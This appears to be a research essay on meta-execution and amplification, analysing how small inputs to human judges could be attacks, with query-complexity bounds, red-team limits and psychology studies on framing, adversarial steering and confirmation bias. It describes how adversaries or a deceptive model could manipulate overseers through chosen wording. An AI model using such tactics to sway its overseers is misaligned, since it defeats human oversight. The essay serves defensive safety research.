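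These systems show that software can do useful work on text its planner never reads, which gives some support to the idea behind meta-execution. But they avoid the hardest part, because the quarantined model still reads the whole hostile text at once. It may be misled by all of it, and the design only limits the consequences. CaMeL does not prevent an email from causing a false summary of itself, as long as no data goes where it should not. A judge's whole job is to produce a summary or verdict, and a false one that breaks no data-flow rule still reaches the user.

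## How small is small enough

Meta-execution does not specify how much a copy may read at once, whether a page, a sentence or a single word. The fourth premise holds only if the pieces are too small for any of them to be an attack, and if somebody can check this.

### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that Christiano's writings suggest two quite different kinds of judge. One, the high-bandwidth judge, has between 15 minutes and a day for a task, reads as much of the material as time allows, and can look at whatever the helpers send back. The research organisation Ought assumed this kind of judge in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, where a worker has 15 minutes for each small part of a job such as writing a research paper.

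A low-bandwidth judge is allowed to see only inputs from a finite set. This limit covers both the original question and the helpers' replies, and anything outside the set has to stay behind a pointer. Saunders understood Christiano to think this was the most likely way to make the judge secure. Christiano also saw some hope for high-bandwidth judges, if training could give the final model good worst-case behaviour.

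Because the set is finite, somebody could show the judge every input and write down the responses. A program could then look up the responses, and the group would work exactly as before. With 100 million inputs and 100 characters per response, the table would take 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task, however often the group consults it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth group could do it. The judge's good sense can affect only the responses to single inputs, so the judge can't be relied on to notice if the wider process goes wrong. The advantage is that people can check a table line by line, which they can't do with a judge who reads freely.

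The table has to cover everything a copy reads during a job. If there are 10⁸ permitted messages and a copy reads a question and two replies, it could face 10²⁴ combinations. Checking each message separately would miss an attack spread over all three, so the limit must apply to the combination. Human judges have a similar problem because they may remember earlier queries, and someone who answers one every 30 seconds answers 960 in an eight-hour day. A computer can start a digital copy afresh for each job, so this problem mainly affects the people who provide the training data.

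One commenter on Saunders's post suggested combining the two kinds of judge. A high-bandwidth group would work out how the low-bandwidth judge should respond to each input, then stop. It might finish using 10¹⁵ copies, whereas a group of 10²⁰ would probably encounter an attack. Another commenter objected that a corrupted group could hide an attack in the responses it designed, and the attack would then reach the people checking them.

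A smaller set of possible inputs is easier to check but limits what the judge can do. A commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* was unsure whether any set would be both small enough to check and large enough for the judge to be useful.

### Query complexity

To decide which inputs are simple, Christiano imagined that someone asks him to pick a query at random. He considers all the ways of choosing that are not actively evil, and uses one of them. In his illustration he types random characters 5 per cent of the time and asks about an event in his own life 2 per cent of the time. Another 15 per cent of the time he sorts the possible questions into a hierarchy and flips a coin at each branch. Otherwise he does something else. The probability that this whole process produces the query Q is µ(Q), and the complexity of Q is

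k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and a query of *k* bits appears on average once in 2ᵏ draws. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2ᵏ queries can have a complexity of *k* bits or less. A limit on complexity therefore produces a finite set of inputs, as Saunders's definition requires.

A short string can be more complex than a long one. The string "xqvjkwpz" has eight letters, and typing at random is about the only harmless way to produce it. Christiano does that once in 20 draws, and eight random letters match this string once in 209 billion tries, so its complexity is about 42 bits. The request "Could you summarise the following text in a few short sentences?" is eight times as long, but its complexity is only 20 bits if one harmless query in a million has exactly this wording.

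The same thing happens with whole words. "Magnesium forgives the sofa" has about 53 bits if the only way to reach it is to draw four words at random from a list of 10,000. The numbers from 1 to 100, typed out with spaces, run to 291 characters but have only about 23 bits if one query in ten million is that sequence.

An input's length limits its complexity, because random typing eventually produces every short string. By this reasoning, a four-letter string can have at most about 23 bits of complexity. If a single short word were enough to manipulate a judge, that attack would count as simple, and breaking queries down would not remove it.

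Christiano also defined complexity for a method of generating queries. Suppose an attacker writes only about money but otherwise writes as harmless people do, and one harmless query in a thousand is about money. A single message may have 60 bits of complexity or more, but the attacker's method has only about 10, because anyone could get the same messages by drawing harmless queries and keeping the one in a thousand about money. Formally, if the attacker sends query Q with probability η(Q) and harmless people send it with probability µ(Q), the method's complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries. Christiano describes it as the number of bits of selection pressure needed to turn harmless queries into the attacker's.

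### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Christiano built µ so that the subqueries of a query would often be simpler than the query itself, as the third premise requires. In his example, half the time the process draws a random query, starts to answer it, and outputs one of the subqueries that come up.

Suppose that every query gives rise to N subqueries, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the parent queries that can lead to the subquery Q′. The process takes this route with probability 1/2, starts from the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and picks Q′ from among the N subqueries with probability 1/N. Adding this up over all the parents gives

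µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because the process can also reach Q′ in other ways. Q′ is simpler than its parent Q when µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this if Q accounts for at most 1/2N of the parents' total probability. In other words, someone who sees only the subquery should have little chance of guessing which query it came from. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu.

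With 16 subqueries per query, the threshold is 1/32, so each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. If 100 equally likely parents lead to Q′, then µ(Q′) is more than 100/32, or 3.1, times µ(Q), and the subquery is at least 1.6 bits simpler than its parent. If only 10 parents lead to it, µ(Q′) is more than 0.31 times µ(Q), so the subquery could be up to 1.7 bits more complex. It may still be simpler, since the process has other ways to reach it. To be sure of removing 5 bits at every split, as in the invented example of the five premises, the group would need 1,024 equally likely parents for each piece.

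Real parent questions are not equally likely, and this often helps against attacks. A bizarre question about a war may lead to the subquery "When did the war end?", which thousands of ordinary questions also produce, so the subquery is far simpler than its parent. Subqueries that keep the strangeness of their parent are more difficult. For example, hardly anything except one particular argument leads to the question of whether its second step is valid, so anyone who sees that question can guess its parent.

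Christiano thought that an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions that makes the network of links from subquestions to questions a "small set expander", in which most links from any small group of points lead out of the group. He did not spell out why this matters, but suppose that 1,000 equally common questions about one conspiracy theory only ever split into one another. If each splits into 16 pieces, there are 16,000 pieces spread over 1,000 questions, so the average question has 16 parents. The formula requires at least 32, so even splitting these questions for ever would not guarantee that they get simpler. In an expander, most of their parents would lie outside the group, and the probability of those parents would count towards the sum.

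The definition, which Christiano himself did not think was the right one, partly moves the difficulty from the third premise to the fourth. Any subquery that a group often produces counts as simple, because µ includes the group's way of splitting questions. If the group often produces a dangerous subquery, that attack becomes simple too, and the simplest attack may fall below the level at which the group stops splitting. A test of the simple queries would therefore have to include the subqueries that the group produces, as well as the questions people think of.

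### Christiano's estimates

To gauge how simple the simplest attack on a person might be, Christiano considered a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher briefed on every known problem. He wrote that he felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and was not sure where in between attacks would start. In bits, the two numbers are about 27 and 100. His process would eventually confine the judge to a billion queries, or about 30 bits, which is slightly beyond the point where he felt safe.

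Christiano thought that testers could check the lower number by brute force. A person who comes up with a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to produce 10⁸. He expected testing to go faster than this, because one attempt at generating queries can yield many samples and the judge only has to see those that might be attacks. He also suspected that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. That higher rate would reduce the 50 years to between five years and 18 days.

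He would have been surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful judge, and he thought people could probably strengthen the judge if it did. He did not report running the search, so these are intuitions. No test of this kind could reach the upper number, 10³⁰ queries, which the same ten people would need about 5 × 10²³ years to produce.

### How many words this allows

Saunders converted the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ into more familiar units. Three of his four conversions are right or very nearly right, but the one for ordinary English seems to be wrong.

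The conversion depends on how predictable English is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time. A letter that is easy to guess carries little information. Shannon estimated that when the reader knows the previous 100 letters, the next one carries roughly one bit. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) had a large language model do the guessing on 925 stories from the online forum Reddit. They measured 2.56 nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits and a token is a word or part of one. They assume three to four characters per token, which again gives about one bit per character.

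An average English word is about 5.5 characters long, including the space, so at one bit per character, 27 bits is about 5 words and 100 bits is about 18.

| Kind of input | Bits per unit | Saunders's range | Recalculated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
| Random lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21 |
| Random words from a list of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
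| Words of ordinary English | about 5.5 | 10 to 38 | about 5 to 18 |

Saunders did not show how he got 10 and 38 words, but dividing 26.6 and 99.7 bits by 2.62 gives those numbers. Shannon's estimate from word frequencies alone is 2.62 bits per letter, or 11.82 bits per word. Saunders seems to have used the per-letter figure as if it were per word, which made his safe range about twice as large as the current estimate allows.

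Even five words may be too many for a judge who reads a message without any context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text becomes more predictable the more of it a model has already seen. Their measurements at 100 characters lie within Shannon's bounds, and on web text the bits per character keep falling out to about 10,000 characters. The opening of a text therefore carries the most bits per character. Adding up Shannon's bounds for each of the first 15 letters suggests that a new text reaches 27 bits within 10 to 19 characters, or two to three words. "No pumps failed" has 15 characters, or between 23 and 37 bits by Shannon's figures, so a copy that read all three words would already be near the limit of what Christiano felt safe with.

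Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 15 minutes takes in about 20,000 bits, so a high-bandwidth judge is far outside the range on any of these estimates.

The group's stock phrases need not use up much of the allowance. Suppose one query in a thousand has the form "What does the word … mean?" That form uses 10 bits, and a limit of 10⁸ queries then leaves room for 100,000 equally common words, so a copy could look up nearly any word in a dictionary, one at a time.

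These word counts are averages, and an attack is unlikely to be average. "Approve this or lose everything" has five words, but it is much rarer among harmless queries than a typical sentence of that length, so its complexity is probably well above 27 bits. A five-word limit would let it reach the judge even though a limit on complexity would block it.

### What 10⁸ harmless queries would prove

Suppose testers draw 10⁸ queries at random from µ and the judge stays cooperative every time. If attacks make up a share *p* of draws, the chance of drawing none is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10⁸, or about e to the power of −10⁸*p*. This falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁸. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that attacks make up fewer than three in 100 million draws. No single attack can be more common than all attacks together, so the simplest one has at least 25 bits.

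This would support the fourth premise, provided that the group never shows a judge a message of 25 bits or more. Below that limit, the attacker's skill does not matter, because every possible message is too simple to be an attack.

The limit is hard to enforce, though, because nobody can calculate µ. A language model could supply rough probabilities, but an attacker could then look for messages that the model wrongly rates as common. An explicit list avoids this problem. A fixed list of 10,000 words gives exactly 10⁸ two-word phrases, and testers could show the judge every one, leaving no untested phrase for an attacker to find. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible. Even then, the test would not quite prove that the judge is safe, because a person may react differently on another day, and 30 seconds may be too short to reveal that a judge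 has quietly stopped cooperating.

A clean result means much less if the judge may read messages outside the tested range. By Christiano's definition, an attacker who applies *b* bits of selection can make any query at most 2ᵇ times as common as it is under µ. The attacker's success rate can therefore be up to 2ᵇ times the rate for random queries. Starting from 3 × 10⁻⁸, the test leaves these possibilities open:

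| Attacker's bits of selection | Highest possible share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in 100 million |
| 10 | 0.003 per cent |
| 20 | 3 per cent |
| 25 | 100 per cent |

An attacker can apply 25 bits by trying about 34 million messages and keeping the best one. With a human judge, this would take 170 person-years at Christiano's pace. But an attacker with a copy of the fast model that imitates the judge could test 10,000 messages a second and finish in less than an hour. Developers can run the same search first, but this protects only against attackers who search no harder than the developers did. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists this as a weakness of training against a red team, because users may later search for failures with more resources than the red team had.

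Many attackers don't need to try out messages at all. Someone who writes an 18-word message chooses every word, and so applies about 100 bits of selection in about a minute. Bits measure how far a message is from a random one, and a person who knows what frightens or flatters people can cover that distance with little effort. This is a good reason to share Christiano's unease about 10³⁰, even though no brute-force search could cover that many queries. The gap between deliberately chosen and random inputs can be wide, as it is for the many image classifiers that fail on adversarial examples but withstand much larger amounts of random noise.

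Testers can imitate such attackers, so Christiano expected deliberate search to find attacks more often. If a red team finds them 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, 100,000 attempts by the team that find nothing provide as much evidence as 10⁸ random ones. But the multiplier is a guess, and it could be close to zero for a kind of attack that nobody on the team has thought of. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a random process that may have a small chance of finding a failure even if it has found none so far. Judges in a working group may also receive different queries from those the testers sampled. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare for random sampling to detect can become much more common when the inputs change.

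The center has therefore looked for ways to estimate the chance of a failure without finding one. Suppose a model fails only when 20 of its features are active at once, and each is active for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance of failure is 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. When the center published this example, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which favors inputs that are more likely to fail and then corrects the estimate for that bias. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a member of the center, reports a method that is more efficient than random sampling for simple networks, on average over random settings of their weights. The center has spent little time so far on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The method also needs access to a network's weights, so it might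 one day help check a model that imitates the human judge, but it can't be used on the judge.

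## Framing effects and biases in very short judgments

Christiano's confidence in 10⁸ queries was an intuition, but psychologists have tested for decades how people respond to short questions. Their experiments mostly measure whether people judge well, while the fourth premise only requires that people stay cooperative. The results still matter because they show what responses someone could elicit from a judge with inputs within the proposed limits.

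### The same facts in different words

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording alone. The best-known example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to imagine that a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72 per cent) chose to save 200 for certain.

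Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. They chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome, although in both versions it meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

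The first version of the problem has 88 words, so no copy in a low-bandwidth group would ever read it whole. But a copy could easily receive just the phrase that changes people's choices, which is "200 people will be saved" in one version and "400 people will die" in the other.

Even shorter wordings can produce other framing effects. In 1988, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated ground beef more favourably when the label said "75% lean" than when it said "25% fat", although the difference shrank once people had tasted the beef. In a 1941 survey experiment by Donald Rugg, more Americans said their country should not "allow" speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them. The table compares these wordings with the range from 27 bits, where Christiano felt fairly safe, to 100 bits, where he did not.

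| Wording | Words | Approximate size | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole disease problem | 88 | 480 bits | 5.5 bits per word of ordinary English |
| "400 people will die" | 4 | 22 bits | 5.5 bits per word of ordinary English |
| "75% lean" | 2 | 20 bits | 100 percentages combined with 10,000 words |
| "forbid" | 1 | 13 bits | One word out of 10,000 |

The figure for "400 people will die" is an average for running text, so the phrase could be somewhat above 27 bits for a copy who reads it without context. The beef label and the single word are below the limit by any reasonable count, so a rule that admits only very simple inputs would let these framings through.

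Large replications support the basic effects. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports on the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological experiments with 36 separate samples and 6,344 people in total. Ten effects replicated consistently, one had weak support and two failed. Gain-loss framing and the allow/forbid question, which Klein and colleagues list among the 13 in their description of the project's data, both replicated consistently. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between people in the United States and elsewhere.

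Most small changes to how a choice looks probably do very little. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes meant to improve people's decisions. After correction for journals' preference for positive results, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. This makes accidental influences on a judge less worrying, but it is less reassuring against an adversary, who can choose the few framings that work.

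### When splitting a question changes the answer

Framing can also come from how the group itself breaks up a task. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. In one, 84 per cent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, 87 per cent took a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three per cent made both choices, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760.

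Together, the two options that most people rejected gave a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. This pair was $10 better than the other whatever happened, yet only 3 per cent chose it. When 86 other people saw the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all of them chose the better one.

These people saw both decisions at once and still treated them separately. In meta-execution, one copy might see only the gains and another only the losses, so neither could notice that their choices combine badly. To prevent this, another copy would have to combine the options before either of them chose. This is easy for two decisions, but the work grows quickly, since 20 decisions with two options each have more than a million combinations.

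A two-stage game shows a similar problem. There is a 75 per cent chance that it ends at once with no prize. Before it starts, players choose what they will get if it continues, either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45. Of 85 people, 74 per cent chose the $30. Another 81 people were offered the same choice with the chances multiplied out, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, and 58 per cent preferred the $45. One participant in ten played for real money.

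People who faced the two-stage game seem to have ignored the first stage, since they answered much like a third set of people who were offered only the choice between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45. A group that breaks up tasks might do the same deliberately, by asking a copy which prize is better if the game continues. The group's answer could then depend on whether it multiplied the chances before or after splitting the question, even if no outsider had tried to influence it.

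### Steering people through many small choices

The researchers in these experiments chose their wording by hand. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead trained an AI adversary to find people's weaknesses. They trained a small neural network to imitate people who had played a simple game without any adversary. The adversary then learned by trial and error which inputs made this network produce the behaviour the adversary was rewarded for. The researchers then tested the adversary on new people.

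In one game, a person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiling face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it did not. Before each turn, an adversary decides which squares will carry a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square overall, but it tries to make the person prefer one target square. It mostly did this by rewarding the target on turns when the person was likely to choose it, and assigning the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

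In another game, people press a key when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary can change only the order of the shapes. The third is a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person receives 20 units of money and may invest some of it with the adversary. The investment triples, and the adversary returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal.

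| Game | What the person sees each time | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | A smiling or sad face | 157 | People chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Key press | A common or rare shape | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, adversary trained for profit | One of five repayments | 209 | The adversary earned more than a player who repaid at random |
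| Trust, adversary trained for fairness | One of five repayments | 155 | The two players' earnings were closer than with random repayments |

The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Some of its extra earnings came from keeping more money, so the game of two squares demonstrates steering more clearly.

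The inputs in these games were tiny. A smiling or sad face carries at most one bit, but 100 of them can carry 100 bits, which allows about 10³⁰ different sequences. This is also the number of inputs at which Christiano felt unsafe. The trust game is a bigger problem for his estimate, because five possible repayments in each of ten rounds give the adversary fewer than ten million sequences, or about 23 bits, over the whole game. That is below the 10⁸ inputs he thought fairly safe. Nobody in the game stopped cooperating, but a limit this small did not prevent exploitation.

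The adversary needed a good imitation of its target. The version trained for people pushed a simple learning algorithm towards the target square only 55 per cent of the time, and the version trained for the algorithm pushed the imitation of people there only 58 per cent of the time. This poor transfer offers little protection if the attacker has a copy of the model that imitates the judge.

Later work suggests that an attacker may not need an imitation. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition that used the same game of two squares to compare psychological principles with mathematical models as ways of influencing choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and matched each one with a single entry. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the best entry was their own hand-written algorithm, which got people to choose the target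 69.8 per cent of the time. It rewarded choices of the target in an easily noticed pattern, and stopped the pattern whenever the person tried the other square.

People lost rewards by following the pattern. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 of the 50 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the competition organisers' paper, instead concludes that mathematical models were the most successful approach. The two papers differ on the best method, but either method would be a problem for a judge.

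Some people are much harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the same kinds of games and classed 36 per cent of people as resistant. They could partly predict susceptibility from people's ordinary behaviour before any manipulation began, using a measure that correlated with it at −0.60. Developers might use such a test to choose judges, although an attacker could also use it to find people to manipulate.

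All of this steering works through memory, so the people who provide the training data are more vulnerable to it than digital copies that start fresh for every job. A copy is still vulnerable if it reads many messages within one job or answers follow-up questions.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Another way to make a judgment small is to give the person very little time. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues took adversarial images that could fool many image classifiers and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations also influenced which of two categories people chose. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that alterations of this kind can slightly bias choices even when people have longer to look.

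These experiments restrict time but not information. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 16 shades of grey contains up to 40,000 bits, while Saunders's conversion allows a low-bandwidth judge only 6 to 24 such pixels. An attacker can make unnoticed changes in thousands of places in a large picture, but a reader can see any change to a two-word phrase such as "75% lean", although they may still be influenced by it.

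Small inputs should not come with a short deadline. A copy that has to judge three words can spend several minutes thinking about them. Hurrying would take away the reasoning that Shah expected to make people more robust than image classifiers.

### Confirmation bias in people who check a model

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied it in people checking an AI model's answers. In their main experiment, 106 freelance workers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

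For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (in fact 75 per cent of the time). After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of research questions GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answer.

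The list of research questions did not help. People who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they assumed the model was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. The list failed partly because of the research questions themselves. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

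In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people answered four questions each after talking with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who only talked with it were right 69 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Another group, who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

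The longer version of the paper that Recchia and colleagues released in 2025 reports that people who read arguments for both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when accuracy matters most for oversight. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. Over all the questions, reading both arguments brought no significant gain in accuracy, and the probabilities people gave were less accurate. Their average error score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who had not read the arguments.

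Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The researchers suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. That works as long as people have knowledge the model lacks, but it gives no protection against a deceptive model with more knowledge than they have.

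Participants read long answers and searched the internet, so these were not short judgments. But the information that set off the bias, whether the model favoured answer A or answer B, is a single bit, which no limit on size could exclude.

Meta-execution could also address this by keeping the model's answer behind a pointer. A copy might have to decide whether a rule of evidence covers a statement without learning which side of the case this would help. Recchia and colleagues also say that, ideally, the judge wouldn't know which answer the model favours. Nobody tested this arrangement in these experiments, and it would fail if the wording of the smaller questions revealed the preferred answer.

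### Mistakes that an adversary can choose

The people in these studies made mistakes while trying to do what was asked, and none turned against the researchers. The results therefore do not show attacks in Christiano's sense and do not refute the fourth premise. If the premise also covered mistakes, it would be false, because people made them in response to "75% lean," which is about as simple as an input can be.

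An adversary often doesn't have to corrupt the judges, because a mistake is enough. Suppose an adversary wants a group to approve a risky plan, and the group faces a choice like the one in the disease problem. The adversary only has to describe the outcomes as deaths instead of rescues. If harmless writers use both descriptions equally often, choosing the one about deaths takes one bit of selection.

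Voting does not stop whoever writes the question from largely deciding the result, because the wording pushes every copy the same way. If 11 copies vote independently and each is as likely to choose the certain programme as the students were, that programme wins 94 per cent of the time when the question is worded in terms of lives saved, but only 2 per cent when it is worded in terms of deaths.

This danger is greatest for judgments about value or risk. The copies who worked on "No pumps failed" had to answer questions such as whether "none" is more than zero, and wording can hardly change the answer. A group is therefore safer if it can break an evaluation into plain questions of fact, but at some point somebody usually has to decide whether a sure loss is better than a gamble.

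### Broken intuitions and four remedies

Christiano considered judgments that can't be broken down any further, in which a person takes in a question within 20 seconds, answers by intuition, and can't explain the answer any further. Most of these intuitions may be sound, but a few may be very unreliable. His example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. An adversary could arrange a task so that its most important step depends on one of these unreliable intuitions.

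He suggested four remedies:

- ask about random variants of the question, with many details changed
- examine the question abstractly for reasons why intuition may be unreliable in this case
- treat the person's reaction as only one piece of evidence
- collect reactions to a range of similar questions and draw a conclusion from all of them.

Christiano gave no test results for these remedies, but the disease problem and the studies of confirmation bias give some idea of how well each would work.

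Random variants help only if the group changes the details that create the framing. Replacing the disease with a flood and the 600 people with 900 would leave the framing unchanged if every variant still counted lives saved. If the group also chooses at random whether to count lives saved or deaths, the adversary can no longer choose the framing. Each copy then chooses the certain programme with a probability of 47 per cent, the average of 72 and 22. With 11 copies voting, that programme wins about 42 per cent of the time, whichever version the adversary sent.

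That is a large improvement in security, but the group's answer is now little better than a coin toss. The remedy also needs information that splitting may have removed. A copy that sees only "200 people will be saved" cannot calculate the number of deaths, because it does not know that 600 people are at risk.

The simpler approach of showing both versions to the same person and letting them sort out the conflict doesn't seem to work. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that the effect persists even when people answer both versions within a few minutes. People who learned that their answers conflicted were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain rescue in one version and the gamble in the other, though they also wanted to be consistent. Sophisticated respondents were as prone to the effect as naive ones. Kahneman and Tversky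 nevertheless recommended framing a problem in several ways to test how far a preference can be relied on.

Abstract inspection has an advantage here because the copy that looks for a framing need not be the one that reacts to it. A copy could check whether a question is worded in terms of gains or losses without reading the rest, then have other copies rewrite it in a standard form. Such rewriting can work well. With the pairs of gambles, everyone chose the better pair once somebody had added up the amounts.

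Often there is no obvious standard form. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people should judge a public health policy by its effect on all deaths, on deaths from disease, or on deaths from the one disease it targets. Each choice itself frames the policy. Inspection also finds only the biases that somebody knows to look for, but the adversary in the game of two squares found its method without being told of any bias.

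People who treat a reaction as evidence need to give it the right weight. Those who talked with GPT-3.5 partly did so, moving about half as far towards its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Overall they still trusted it slightly too much, typically putting a probability of 81 per cent on answers that were right 75 per cent of the time. The main experiment gives stronger reason for concern, because people counted a failure to find contradicting information as support for the model, although 20 minutes of searching in an unfamiliar field would often miss a real error. A group could use fixed rules for weighing evidence instead, but it would first have to measure how reliable each kind of reaction is.

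Psychologists discovered these biases by comparing answers to many similar questions. A single answer to the disease problem looks reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares answers across versions. A group could compare its own members' answers in the same way and learn that they avoid risk when a question mentions gains and seek it when a question mentions losses. Averaging the answers would not be enough, because if all the questions count lives saved, the average will have the same bias and the group will be more confident in the result.

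Christiano thought that if an intuition passed all these tests, it would be unclear why it should still count as a vulnerability. The disease problem gives one possible reason. People stand by both of their answers on reflection, yet the answers contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. His remedies can expose such a contradiction and stop the adversary from choosing the wording. But the group still has to approve or reject the plan, and the remedies don't determine which answer it should keep.

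## Persuasive arguments and the effect of cutting them into steps

A judge who sees through every trick of wording could still be persuaded of something foolish. Christiano imagined a judge whose beliefs usually become more accurate after hearing a human argument. This judge may later have to assess arguments from an AI far more capable than any person. Some of these might be "unreasonably compelling", meaning that they would convince the judge without giving a good reason to accept the conclusion. In the extreme case, anyone who could produce such arguments could convince the judge of almost anything.

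Handling words separately, as with the magic phrase, does not help against a persuasive argument, because some copy eventually has to judge whether the argument is good. If that copy opens every pointer and relies on its intuition, it is no safer than someone who read the whole argument at the start.

### Checking an inference without reading it

Christiano responds by splitting up the evaluation as well. A copy receives the question "does conclusion #1 follow from premises #2 and #3?", in which the numbers are pointers to the actual statements, and has to decide how to answer it before opening any of them.

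Suppose the argument is "Every safe dam passes inspection. This dam passed inspection. Therefore this dam is safe." Three other copies each read one statement and report only its form. Premise #2 becomes "every #4 has the property #5", premise #3 becomes "#6 has the property #5", and the conclusion becomes "#6 is a #4". The first copy can see that the conclusion does not follow, because things other than #4 may also have the property. It sees this without learning that the argument was about a dam or that the conclusion was reassuring. This could matter because people tend to accept invalid arguments when they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias.

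Some copy still has to confirm that "inspection" means the same thing in both premises. An arguer who switches between two senses of a word needs that copy to miss the difference, so the attack now has to work through a question only a few words long.

Few arguments about what to do are this tidy. "The dam has stood for forty years, so it will stand for another ten" has no logical form worth checking, and assessing it takes some knowledge of how dams age. Christiano believed people can find procedures for judging such arguments that are at least slightly more abstract than a gut reaction, and also more accurate. He considered this largely an empirical question and thought the method was most likely to fail here. The copies might be unable to evaluate real arguments through pointers, and would then have to read them directly.

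### An argument that convinces at every level

Even if the copies can evaluate arguments abstractly, it is still unclear whether this makes them more secure. Christiano concluded that a person's evaluation of an argument seems incorrect if the person, fully understanding how it went, would not think that they should have been persuaded. Suppose a reliable friend tells an engineer that tomorrow she will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly, and come to believe that a dam is unsafe. She may as well believe it today. If the friend instead says that she will be convinced because the speaker weeps, the prediction gives her no reason to believe anything about the dam.

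A group can apply this test to itself. One copy finds an argument convincing. A second copy reads only an account of how the first copy reached that conclusion, such as "I concluded that #1 followed from #2 and #3", and decides whether those steps should have convinced anyone. If both copies accept a bad argument, one of the steps may have looked valid when it wasn't, and a later round of amplification can split that step further. Otherwise, the second copy misjudged the account, and a third copy could review its reasoning in the same way.

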